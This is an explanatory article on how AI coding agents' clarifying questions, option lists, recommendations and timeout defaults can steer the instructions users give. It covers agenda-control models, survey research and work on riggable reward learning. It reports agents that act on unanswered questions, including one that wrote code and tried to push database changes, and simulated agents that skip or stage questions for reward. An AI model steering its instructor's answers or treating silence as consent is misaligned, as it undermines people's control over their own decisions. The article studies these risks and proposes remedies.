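# How AI agents can ask what a user wants without steering the answer

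## How can an agent's question change the instruction it gets back?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as editing code, searching the web or changing a database. People direct it in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. When an instruction could mean several things, the agent can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question to settle the meaning before it acts. Asking is often safer, but the question's wording and layout affect the answer, and the agent then acts on that answer.

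Suppose a manager tells a coding agent to "clean up the old customer records". The manager wants it to merge and correct a batch of customers from an earlier system, which is full of duplicates and misspelt addresses, but the agent doesn't know this. It might ask, "What would you like done with the old records, and which ones count as old?" The manager would probably describe the batch. If the agent instead asks, "How long should a customer be inactive before I delete the record?" and offers one, two or five years, a manager in a hurry could easily pick five as the cautious choice without noticing the word "delete". Or the agent might write, "I'll archive everyone inactive for two years unless you object", and treat the manager's silence as agreement, even if the manager is at lunch and hasn't seen the message. The manager wants the same thing in all three cases, but the agent could end up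 correcting, deleting or archiving records depending on how it asks.

The question about what to do with the records is an open question, because the person answers in their own words without seeing any options. The question about one, two or five years is a closed question, because the person chooses among options that the agent wrote. Designers knew the trade-off before coding agents existed. According to Google's *Questions*, a guide for people who build voice assistants, open questions (there called "wide-focus") give the best insight into what users want but can put them on the spot, while closed questions are easy to answer but can feel limiting. Google recommends closed questions for resolving ambiguity. The guide also says that good conversation design makes users feel that they can say anything, "but in reality, the dialog directs them along pre-scripted paths."

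### Why obedience makes the problem sharper

The manager in the example is the instructor, the person whose instructions the agent should follow (usually called the "user" in products and experiments). The control channel is the route by which a person directs and corrects an agent. It carries the original request, any interruption or veto, and the answers to the agent's questions. An agent is corrigible if it accepts direction and correction through that channel and does not try to shape or escape them.

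A leading question from an agent distorts the answer, as it would in a poll, but the agent then carries out that answer as an instruction. The instruction has the instructor's full authority, and anyone who later reads the log will see that the agent asked and the person decided. An agent could therefore follow every answer exactly and still fail the second half of the definition, because it influenced those answers.

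An agent can steer the answer without intending to. If it guesses that the manager wants something deleted, it will list ways to delete it, because those are the interpretations it has thought of. The manager picks one, and the choice looks like confirmation of the guess. If the guess was wrong, the reply won't show it, because none of the options let the manager say so.

A small piece of notation makes the point more exact. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained agents to ask clarifying questions before starting long research tasks. They describe the user's answer at turn *t* as a draw from a probability distribution:

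*u*ₜ ~ P( · | *I*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ )

Here *I* is the user's intent, *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and *x*ₜ is the question. The agent cannot see *I*, which stays fixed for the whole dialogue, so in this model a question can reveal what the user wants but cannot change it. The answer still depends on *x*ₜ, because rephrasing the question can change the probabilities of the different answers even when the intent and the history stay the same. A shift towards the option that the agent favours is directional influence. After the last turn, a summarizing agent condenses the whole exchange, including the questions, into a refined request for the agent that does the research. The wording of a question can therefore affect the final instruction both through the user's answer and directly.

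This kind of training gives an agent little reason to avoid leading questions. Luo and colleagues reward a question for being close in meaning to the intents it should uncover, give extra credit for asking one thing at a time, and penalize repetition and irrelevance. A question that already contains the right guess would probably score at least as well as a neutral one. In the later stage of training, the simulated user answers strictly from a prepared list of intents, so a leading question shouldn't change its answers the way it might change a tired manager's. Real people may also start without a fully formed intent, which the simulation doesn't account for.

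Evaluations can also miss questions that steer the answer. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) rewards assistants for asking clarifying questions. An assistant that faces an incomplete request loses four points out of ten if its questions do not target the most critical missing information. The benchmark tests for manipulation separately, with simulated users who hold some eccentric value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must trade it off against something conventional like money. A clarifying question that targets the right gap but favours one answer could do well on the first test, and the second test would not cover it.

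### The routes of influence

The most basic way a question can change the instruction is through the options it offers. If the list leaves out a possible reading of the request, the person has to think of it unaided and find a way to say it. The wording of an option can also affect the answer, since "remove stale entries" and "permanently delete 4,000 customers" can describe the same operation. Finally, there can be an order effect, where people's choices change only because of an option's place in the list.

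Marking an option as recommended tells the person which one the agent favours, which is useful but also makes them more likely to choose it. A default goes further because it takes effect if the person does nothing, so the agent treats silence as an answer. A separate body of empirical research examines how strongly recommendations and defaults influence people.

Finally, an agent can change the instruction through what it doesn't ask, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the question. The agent that asked how long a customer should be inactive had already decided, without asking, that the job was deletion.

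### How current agents ask

Several coding agents now have a dedicated tool for clarifying questions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool is called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, each call can contain one to four questions, with two to four options each. Claude, the underlying model, writes all of them. The surrounding application displays the questions and returns the user's selections, but its developers cannot add their own questions. They can turn on visual previews of the options, and Claude then decides where a preview would help.

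Anthropic acknowledges that the options "won't always cover what users want" and advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. If developers leave it out, users can choose only from the listed options.

OpenAI publishes the code of its coding agent, Codex, including the model's instructions for using its question tool. *Feat: request user input tool* (Rao, 2026) added the tool on 19 January 2026. It allowed up to three questions, with two or three options wherever the model offered any. The model was to put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. It was to show no options for free-form questions, so the design left room for open questions.

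A planning prompt from OpenAI in early 2026 also dealt with silence. Where several approaches were reasonable, the model should ask the user to choose, offer two to four mutually exclusive options and include a recommended default. If the user skipped the question, the model should go ahead with the recommended option and record it as an assumption. The record at least gives the user a chance to find the decision later. One of the sample questions in the prompt shows how much the wording can do:

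| Option | Description shown to the user |
|---|---|
| Ship fast (Recommended) | Minimal changes, pragmatic shortcuts, faster delivery. |
| Robust & maintainable | Cleaner abstractions, more refactor, better long-term stability. |
| Performance-first | Optimize latency/throughput even if complexity rises. |
| Other | Specify a different priority or constraint. |

The third option's description states its drawback. The recommended option's description only hints at one with the word "shortcuts", and it calls those "pragmatic". The difference was probably unintentional. But in this design the agent writes the recommended option, describes it, lists it first, labels it as recommended and adopts it if the user doesn't answer. A user who picks that option may agree with it, trust the label or just be taking the first one listed, and nobody can tell which from the log.

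The rule about skipped questions comes from one version of the prompt, which OpenAI's *Plan prompt (#9877)* soon cut from about 220 lines to about 40. Cunningham's *Agent IDE* describes a January 2026 revision to the interface that added "Other/None" answers and a confirmation step for unanswered questions. By September, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a test version let questions wait in the terminal while the agent kept working. Skipping one of these questions sends no reply, which is better than sending a yes, but the agent must still decide how to proceed. Users can choose one of the agent's options with a single keypress, but they have to type a different interpretation into an editable "Other" field at the end of the list.

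GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot command-line agent a similar tool, ask_user, which lets the agent ask the user follow-up questions and confirm assumptions before it starts coding. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* announces a tool of the same name that can present options.

In all of these, the model strongly influences the text users see. For *Structured Input Showdown*, a developer specified the exact wording of questions and options, then compared what several agents displayed. Claude Code shortened long descriptions, and Codex often reduced a paragraph to just a label. Anyone who drafts a question carefully to remove bias will need software that enforces the wording, because a prompt alone may not.

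### The designers' reason

The Claude Code team built questions this way to save time. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), team member Thariq Shihipar recalls that answering questions in plain text felt like it took "an unnecessary amount of time". The team first tried attaching questions to the plan that Claude submits for approval, but this confused Claude because an answer might contradict the plan. Next they asked Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format with the options in brackets, but it sometimes added sentences or dropped options. The separate tool solved both problems. It shows the questions in a dialog, gives the user several options, and pauses the agent until the user answers.

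Users left long jobs running and came back to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask a question. For a time in 2026, Claude Code therefore continued by itself if the user didn't answer before a timer ran out. Users objected, and Anthropic made the dialogs wait by default and the timer optional. Thariq Shihipar later apologized on Hacker News, explaining that the question tool had been blocking long-running jobs and that he had not really intended it as a safety gate, although some users had come to treat it as one. Tsukuboshi (2026) reports in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that, with the timer on, the agent proceeds with whichever option was selected when the time ran out.

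Codex questions can also carry a time limit, after which the program may resolve them without the user. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) explains how to remove a 60-second limit, but at the end of July 2026 users were still waiting for a simple setting to turn it off. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the agent wrote code after its planning questions expired, and that it also tried to push changes to a database.

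Concern for speed also keeps agents from asking some questions. OpenAI's guidance for its GPT-5.3-Codex model is to proceed on reasonable assumptions and not to end on clarifications "unless truly blocked". In Claude Code, the helper agents to which Claude hands parts of a job cannot use the question tool. In its planning prompt, OpenAI told the agent to look up facts it could find by searching the code, and to ask early about preferences that only the user could supply. Looking up facts spares the user some questions without deciding anything on the user's behalf. But an agent that assumes what the user prefers is deciding for the user, and the GPT-5.3-Codex guidance leaves the agent to judge which assumptions are reasonable.

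Luo and colleagues point out that a research agent may browse and read for half an hour before anyone discovers that it misunderstood the request, so a quick question can save a lot of work. Users disagree about the format. Among the replies to Shihipar, one person found the multiple-choice dialog much easier than plain-text questions, while another called it the most annoying thing in the product and wanted to turn it off.

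Four remedies aim to make a question steer the answer less, though none helps if the agent never asks. The agent can ask an open question first and show options only after the person replies. It can randomize the order of the options so that no interpretation always benefits from coming first. It can keep its recommendation out of the list and label it plainly as its own view. Or it can have the user write the interpretation and then work from that text. Each remedy may take more of the user's time, typing or mental effort, and users may leave more questions unanswered as a result.

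## How far can questions alone steer a person, and how is that measured?

Economists and political scientists studied this kind of power long before chatbots existed, under the name of agenda control. An agenda is the order in which people narrow down their options, and whoever sets it can affect the outcome without changing anyone's mind. A clarifying question sets an agenda for one person. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, became interested in the subject when their large flying club was about to vote on which aircraft to have and they had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone could control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone.

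### A model with nothing but questions

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) worked out how far an AI assistant could steer a single user through its questions. In one example, a restaurant search, the assistant asks whether the user wants casual or fine dining and narrows the choice with each reply. The assistant in their model never lies, argues or praises anything. It only chooses the questions, but it may choose them to serve an aim the user doesn't share, such as profit or showing people a wider range of sources.

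There are *n* items, and each has one value to the user and another to the assistant's operator. The assistant asks a question that splits the remaining items into groups. The user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average, which the assistant then splits again. If groups tie, the user picks the one the assistant prefers. The conversation ends when the user picks a group with only one item.

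If the assistant knows what every item is worth to the user, it can steer the user to any item worth at least the overall average by asking just one question, "This item, or something else?"

1. All the items together are worth *nm*, so the others are worth *nm* − *v*.
2. There are *n* − 1 others, so their average is (*nm* − *v*) / (*n* − 1).
3. Since *v* is at least *m*, that average is at most *m*.
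4. The chosen item is worth at least *m*, so the user takes it.

The assistant cannot steer the user to an item worth less than *m*, the average value of the full set, however many questions it asks. Each question splits the remaining items into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average. That average is at least as high as the average before the split, so the final item must be worth at least *m*.

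Take four items worth 6, 0, 0 and 10 to the user, with an overall average of 4.

| Question | Item named | Average of the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The first, or something else?" | 6 | 3.3 | The user gets 6 |
| "The second, or something else?" | 0 | 5.3 | The user refuses, and gets 6 or 10 later |
| "The last, or something else?" | 10 | 2 | The user gets 10 |

The user's tastes are the same in every row. The results differ because the worthless items lower the average of "something else". If the list held only the 6 and the 10, the average would be 8 and the assistant could not bring about the 6. The more worthless items there are, the worse the outcome the assistant can bring about. Among four items, one worth a third of the best can win if the other two are worth nothing, and among 101 items, one worth a hundredth of the best can win if the other 99 are worth nothing.

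The user would probably not notice, so a satisfaction survey would not detect the problem. Banchio and colleagues prove that users in this model never wish they had picked a different group earlier. Someone who took the 6 turned down a group that averaged 3.3, and nothing they saw suggests a mistake.

### What the result depends on

The model makes the strong assumption that the user sees only averages. If users could see the best item in each group and chose by it, they would end up with the 10 whatever the assistant asked. The manager with the old customer records is closer to this case. If asked "Shall I archive the inactive customers, or do something else?", a manager who already wants the duplicates merged will say "something else" and explain. The model comes from item search, and it applies best to instructors who must choose among things they can't yet judge, such as four database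 designs they have never used.

The user is also short-sighted and compares only the groups on offer now. In the example, anyone who refuses the 6 is certain to get the 10, since it is the only remaining item worth at least 3.3. The user can't know that, because an average of 3.3 might also mean three items worth 3.3 each. For a user who thinks ahead, "something else" is a gamble that could yield anything from 3.3 to 10. Some people would take it, so the question would no longer guarantee that the user ends up with the 6.

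Finally, Banchio and colleagues relax two restrictions in the basic model by letting users leave and letting the assistant hide items. If users have a worthwhile alternative elsewhere and the assistant does not know how good it is, the best policy includes every item some of the time. If users stay regardless and know nothing about what is missing, the best policy is to show only the item the operator values most. An agent that omits a reading of an instruction gains the same advantage if the person who gave it doesn't think of that reading unaided.

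Questions can steer a person even when no averages are involved. Hauser (1986), in *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, studied shoppers who first choose a group of products and then a product within it. He proved that only one probabilistic rule of choice is unaffected by every such grouping, the rule under which the odds between any two products stay the same whatever else is on offer. Many people don't choose that way. They may pick a feature that matters to them, drop every product without it, and repeat until one product is left. In one of Hauser's numerical examples, a shopper following this procedure has a 0.1% chance of choosing the weakest of four products. If the shopper must first choose between two pairs, and the weakest product is paired with the strongest, the chance rises to 12.5%. The shopper may choose that pair because of the strongest product, and the weakest then has a one-in-four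 chance of being chosen from it.

Hauser also found groupings that make no difference to such a shopper. If televisions come as portables and consoles, each in colour and in black and white, then asking "Portable or console?" first does not change the final odds. A first question that separated colour consoles and black-and-white portables from the other two types would change them. These results come from theorems and constructed examples, with no real shoppers, but they suggest being wary of questions that group options with nothing in common.

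An assistant's choice of topic can also steer people who know exactly what they want. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a test with a synthetic shopping agent in which only the question policy changes. The platform asks about a feature on which the sponsored product excels. For a laptop with a long battery life, it asks about battery life, and the user may truthfully answer that longer is better. The program that makes the recommendation has no information about the sponsor and follows the answer faithfully, but it can still recommend an inferior laptop because the platform never asked about weight, which the user cares about more. The test demonstrates the mechanism, but it involved no human shoppers, so it does not show how often the mechanism leaves real shoppers worse off.

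### When the assistant does not know the user's values

Real assistants have to guess what users value, so Banchio and colleagues also ask how well an assistant can steer a user it knows nothing about. They compare what the operator earns with what it would have earned if the assistant had known everything about the user, and look for the policy that does best on this comparison in the worst case.

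Suppose the operator earns 100 from each of items A, B and C, and 1 from item D, and the assistant always offers A first. One user values the four items at 0, 4, 0 and 12, an average of 4. If the assistant had started with "B, or something else?", this user would have taken B, whose value ties with the average. Instead, the user refuses A, and the remaining items average 5.3, so the user would now refuse B as well. The user ends up with D and the operator earns 1. Whichever item the assistant always offers first, some user will end up with D when a different first offer would have sold a more profitable item.

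If the assistant instead picks A, B or C at random, it offers B first a third of the time, and its expected earnings from this user rise from 1 to 34. In general, the best randomized policy makes one recommendation at a time and draws a new one at random after each refusal. It secures more than 1/(*n* − 1) of what a fully informed assistant could earn, whatever the user's values. With a fixed policy, that share can be arbitrarily close to zero in the worst case.

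In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed policy to a waiter who always starts by recommending the most expensive dish. Some customers accept, and others ignore the advice. Banchio treats this predictability as a weakness of the algorithm, and for the operator it is. The user in the example would prefer the predictable assistant, because a third of the time the random one leaves them with an item worth 4 instead of 12. Under the random policy, items that are more profitable for the operator are also at least as likely to come first as less profitable ones. An assistant that varies its questions at random is therefore not necessarily neutral.

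### Measuring the influence

To measure how questions affect real people, an evaluator has to compare users who were asked different questions. The simplest sound design randomly assigns users to two interfaces that differ only in how the agent asks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from how the agent asked.

A standard measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answers, which statisticians call the total variation distance:

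*D* = ½ Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Here *aᵢ* is the share of users who gave answer *i* with interface A, and *bᵢ* is the share with interface B. The sum is halved because a shift from one answer to another is counted twice, once as a fall in the first answer's share and once as a rise in the second's. Invented figures for the customer records show how this works.

| Answer | Interface A | Interface B | Change |
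|---|---|---|---|
| Merge and correct | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Archive | 25% | 20% | −5 |
| Delete | 15% | 40% | +25 |
| No reply | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The absolute changes add up to 50, so *D* is 25 percentage points. At least a quarter of the answers would have to change to turn one column into the other. "No reply" needs its own row because some agents act when they get no reply.

*D* doesn't show which way the answers moved. To measure directional influence, the evaluator calculates the change in the share of users choosing the option that the agent favours. If the agent favoured deletion, the interface raised that share by 25 percentage points, the most that this value of *D* allows. If it favoured archiving, the interface lowered that share slightly. The evaluator must therefore record which option the agent favours before the agent asks, for instance by having it write down its best guess.

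Small samples can mislead. If two groups of 100 people see the same interface and choose between two equally popular options, their results will differ by five or six percentage points on average, just by chance. An evaluator should therefore compare *D* with the difference expected from chance, not with zero.

The agent may favour an option because it is the best one, in which case users might choose it without being steered once they understand the choice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment that avoided this problem by randomly designating one product in five as sponsored. Quality could not then explain a preference for sponsored products, and people choosing blindly would have picked one about 20% of the time. When a chat assistant only placed sponsored products first, 26.8% of participants chose one. That was 4.4 points more than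 with a search page, a difference that chance could easily explain. A subtle form of persuasion in the chat raised the share by 13.8 points over placement alone. These shopping percentages are a poor guide to coding instructions, but the method transfers well. An evaluator could pick an interpretation at random, tell the agent to favour it, and see whether users' answers shift towards it.

Without random assignment, steering is much harder to establish. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined real conversations and classified 18.3% of the turns as successful steering by the chatbot and 24.6% as failed attempts, with no attempt in the remaining 57.1%. Those figures show how often people went along with the chatbot's suggestions, but some of those people may have been about to ask for the same thing.

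### Telling steering from informing

A large shift does not show that anyone was harmed. If interface B mentioned that most of the old customers had asked the company to erase their data, many managers would rightly switch to deletion. The table would look the same if interface B had instead hidden the word "delete" in a question about years of inactivity.

People's answers can also shift when the agent favours no option. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without advocating any values or recommending an action. The conversations still temporarily moved participants' priorities towards personal concerns. An evaluator could detect this as a change in people's answers, but not as movement towards a favoured option, because there was none.

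An evaluator needs an outside standard to decide whether a shift is good or bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses results from deliberative polling, in which a random sample of citizens answers a set of policy questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. The change in their answers serves as a model of how people's views move when they learn more. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six language models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals from four earlier polls. The rest, a control group, talked about travel.

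On average, the policy conversations moved opinion in directions similar to the earlier polls and the travel conversations did not, which is some evidence that the models were mostly informing people. However, the citizens' views had drawn closer together during the polls, while the spread of opinion grew slightly among people who talked to the models, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that two processes can produce similar opinions in different ways.

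The standard comes from politics, where users discuss a proposal for about ten minutes. A clarifying question may get only ten seconds, but the idea could still carry over. An evaluator could give a third group of users every reading of the instruction, a description of what each would do, and plenty of time. If interface B moves hurried users closer to this group's answers, it is probably informing them, and if it moves them further away, it is probably steering them. A simpler check is to show users the finished work and ask whether it is what they meant. Similarly, participants in the shopping experiment could reconsider whether to keep their product or take cash after learning which products were sponsored. GATE, a study in which language models interviewed people about their preferences, also checked for shifted preferences. All of these checks are harder to interpret if people form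 a preference only after seeing information about the choice, a possibility that *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested with sweater shoppers.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

An experiment can test only the interfaces that people have built. A more ambitious aim is an agent that could not gain by steering the answer, whatever it asked. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give two exact definitions of what this would require. They consider an agent that learns its reward function, the score it should maximize, while already acting to maximize it. Such an agent has an incentive to learn whichever score is easiest to earn.

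Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. They call this kind of learning riggable.

Learning is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever the agent does. In symbols, for a policy π, possible histories *h* and reward functions *R*, the sum

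Σₕ P(*h* | π) · E[*R* | *h*]

must not depend on π. The child's learning meets this condition if each parent, independently, is equally likely to say either thing. The child then has no way to make "banker" more likely.

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on facts about the world, written μ, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter:

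P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*)

This holds if the parents are certain to agree. The child doesn't know which career they have in mind, but asking either parent uncovers the same fact. It fails when the parents answer independently, because they may disagree. The child's choice of parent then determines the outcome, even though the child couldn't predict how.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess on a side chosen by coin toss and is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns points for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing at chess is easier than winning.

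For a clarifying question, unriggability would mean that no available wording changes the average instruction the agent expects to act on. If the agent takes every answer literally, *D* would have to be zero between any two interfaces it could use. That would rule out directional influence but not every kind of error. Suppose half of all managers want to delete their records and half want to keep them, but everyone misreads a double negative in the agent's question and gives the opposite of the answer they intended. The answers still split evenly, so *D* is zero even though every manager gets the wrong result.

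To be uninfluenceable, the agent would have to treat the answer as evidence of what the manager wanted before it asked, and allow for the effect of its own wording. Suppose again that half of managers want deletion. With a neutral question, 90% of those who want deletion choose it, and so do 10% of the others. With a leading question, the figures are 95% and 60%.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
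|---|---|---|
| Managers who choose deletion | 50% | 77.5% |
| Chance that a manager who chose it wants it | 90% | 61% |
| Chance that a manager who did not choose it wants it | 10% | 11% |

An agent that takes answers literally can raise the share of managers who choose deletion from 50% to 77.5% by asking the leading question, so its learning is riggable. An agent that allows for the wording gains nothing by asking it. After a leading question, this agent puts the probability that a manager who chose deletion wants it at only 61%, and its average estimate across all managers is 50% with either question.

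That agent would need to know how its wording affects people, which the randomized experiments are designed to measure. It would also be free to second-guess its instructor, which is worrying. A corrigible agent that has reason to doubt an answer should ask a better question, because acting against the answer would take the decision away from the person.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple simulated agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, with a small penalty for every step. In one version, the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", but it still went to ask her before collecting the money because only her actual answer would give it the banker's reward. The detour reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. In another version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent avoided them, left the question unanswered and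 collected the money. It expected a reward of 4.9, but by the correct standard it scored −0.1. These agents were not trained to be devious, and a coding agent with the same incentives might ask for an approval it could already predict, just to have it in the log, or skip a question because the answer would be inconvenient.

The paper's remedy is to tie the agent's goal to an answer it cannot affect. For example, the agent might be told to follow the instruction somebody would have put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the person would have written. In the grid, the corrected agents followed whatever the mother would say if asked, and went straight to the right square in both versions above. For a clarifying question, the equivalent would be to follow the answer the manager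 would have given to a fixed, neutral question.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. This is a problem for corrigible agents, because people need to be able to correct them as they work. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

Both definitions also leave open what to do if a question changes what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him, because his later approval soon outweighs his initial dislike. A system that sticks to his first preferences would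 not convert him, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people may not want or made the system so cautious that it would do nothing in many settings.

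## Does asking an open question before showing options help?

Armstrong and colleagues wanted agents to learn from answers the agents could not affect. An agent that has to ask someone can only approximate this, for example by asking an open question before showing any options. This design has four steps.

1. The agent asks, in one neutral sentence, what the user wants.
2. The user answers in their own words, and the software saves the text unaltered.
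3. The agent works out what the answer leaves unclear.
4. It offers options for those points only, and every option has to fit the saved answer.

Suppose the agent with the customer records asks, "What would you like done with the old records?" The manager types, "The batch from the old system is full of duplicates. Merge them and fix the addresses." That answer rules out deleting or archiving inactive customers, and the agent never had to mention either. It doesn't cover what to do when two copies of a customer have different phone numbers, so the agent offers to keep the newer number, keep both, or list the conflicts for the manager to check. The manager probably hadn't thought about phone numbers, so the options help, and none of them changes the decision to merge the duplicates.

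Saving the reply word for word prevents the agent's paraphrase from changing its meaning. If the agent shortens the reply to "clean up legacy records", it brings back the ambiguity its question was meant to resolve. The software can also check later answers against the saved text. If the manager then picks an option that removes customers, the software can show the two answers side by side and ask which one is correct.

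### What a list does to people's answers

A list suggests answers that people might not have thought of and draws their attention away from answers that aren't on it. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for questions about memory. If a survey lists past events and asks which ones people remember, the list reminds them, and the researcher can't tell who would have remembered unaided.

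A list of options also influences how people answer later questions. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to bring up ideas from those questions when they answer an open one next. The Center therefore tends to put its open questions near the start. An agent that shows its options before asking "Or did you have something else in mind?" has asked its open question too late.

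Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (*Science*, 1987). They randomly split a sample of Americans and asked both halves to name the most important problem facing the country. One half answered in their own words, and only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. The other half heard those four problems as options and were explicitly invited to name a different one if they preferred, yet 60% chose one of the four. On the measure *D* from the previous section, answers to the two versions of the question were at least 58 percentage points apart.

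Schuman and Scott built that list from problems that people rarely mention, which a sensible agent wouldn't do, so the gap is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Schuman's earlier comparisons with Stanley Presser used more natural lists. One question asked what people would most prefer in a job. The closed form, which Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* reproduces, offered high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) reports that virtually everyone who saw these options chose one of them, but nearly 60% of the people who answered freely gave an answer that was not among the five. Another question asked for the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. "To think for themselves" was chosen by 61.5% of people when it was on the list, but given by only 4.6% when there was no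 list.

Pew ran a similar comparison after the 2008 presidential election, asking voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some answered in their own words, while others heard five issues in random order and could still name another. The economy was the top answer in both groups, but 58% of those who heard the list chose it, compared with 35% of those who answered freely.

| Answer | Closed form | Open form |
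|---|---|---|
| Country's main problem: one of four rarely mentioned ones | 60% | about 2% |
| Children should learn to think for themselves | 61.5% | 4.6% |
| Voting issue: the economy | 58% | 35% |
| Voting issue: anything off the list | 8% | 43% |
| Job preference: anything off the list | almost none | nearly 60% |

These gaps don't show which form came closer to what people really thought. Schuman and Scott also asked people about the most important event or change of the previous fifty years. About 1% named the invention of the computer unprompted, but about 30% chose it from a list of five. It would be odd to call all of that 30% misled, since many had probably not thought of the computer as an event until they saw it listed, and then decided it mattered more than whatever they would have said.

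Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, warned against reading poll percentages as a literal picture of opinion and against dismissing them as whatever the pollster wanted. He thought that two versions of a question each reveal something different. An agent that asks the open question first learns what the user had in mind, and if it shows options later, it can see what changed. Without that first answer, it can't tell how much the list influenced the user's choice.

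### Why an "Other" box is a weak safeguard

Most of the coding agents' question tools let the user type an answer that isn't on the list. The people in Schuman and Scott's experiment and Pew's voters could also give an unlisted answer. If Pew's two groups were alike, around 43% of the voters who heard the list would have named an unlisted issue if asked an open question. Only 8% did after hearing the list, so roughly four fifths of that 43% chose a listed issue instead. Some may have found a listed issue that covered their own answer, since a worry about jobs can go under "the economy", and others may have changed their minds.

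Schuman and Presser happened to ask what the country's most important problem was in early 1977, during a bitterly cold winter with shortages of natural gas. Roughly a fifth of the people who answered freely named shortages of food or energy. Among people given a list of answers that didn't include shortages, almost nobody brought them up. An agent's list will also leave out answers that users have in mind if the agent has misunderstood the job.

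In *Survey Research*, a review of the field, Krosnick (1999) concluded that people generally pick from the options listed and ignore the chance to volunteer an answer, even when the best answer is missing. A closed question therefore works only if its options are comprehensive, which Krosnick thought was hard to ensure.

These results come from surveys, where a careless answer has no consequences for the respondent. A manager who stands to lose customer records has more reason to type a correction. But the survey respondents only had to say their own answer aloud, while users of a coding agent have to type theirs when they could choose a listed option with a single keypress. The manager may also assume the list is an expert's account of what is possible. So an "Other" option probably works poorly when agents ask questions too, but the survey percentages don't apply to agents.

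An "Other" box is still worth having because some people use it, but low use doesn't show that the list was complete. If a developer finds in the logs that 8% of users typed their own answer, the options may still not have suited all of the other 92%. Pew's closed question produced the same 8%, even though its list left out common answers.

Survey researchers often improve a list of options by asking an open question in a pilot study and turning the most common answers into options. Salganik and Levy let people add options during the survey itself, for later participants to vote on. When the New York City Mayor's Office used their method to collect ideas for a greener city, it started with 25 ideas from its earlier outreach, and residents contributed 464 more. An assistant that asks thousands of people the same clarifying question could build its options this way. If only one person will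 ever give an instruction, the assistant could ask that person the open question first and build the options from their answer.

### Are open answers reliable, and do people give them?

In the 1940s, one division of a US government research bureau insisted on closed survey questions and another on open ones. According to Krosnick, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld mediated and judged that both kinds produced about equally good data, so open questions didn't seem worth the extra cost. Closed questions gradually took over, mostly because they are easier to analyse.

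Later work removed two old worries about open questions: that inarticulate people would struggle to answer them, and that people would mention whatever came to mind first instead of what mattered most to them. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) found that almost everyone responded to the open questions in a series of American political surveys, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question, not unable to answer open questions in general. In an experiment reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found that open answers, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Krosnick also points to some rediscovered studies from the 1920s and 1930s in which open questions were more reliable and valid than closed ones.

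Haaland and colleagues describe the choice between an open question and a list of options as a trade-off between bias and noise. Open answers are less biased by the researcher's options, but they vary more in length, effort and clarity. In one study of economic forecasts, a person might explain a prediction by writing only that they had used their knowledge of economics. A survey analyst who reads that a month later can't use it, but an agent can ask what the person meant, so noise should be less of a problem for the agent. Bias is harder to correct later because a biased answer looks clear.

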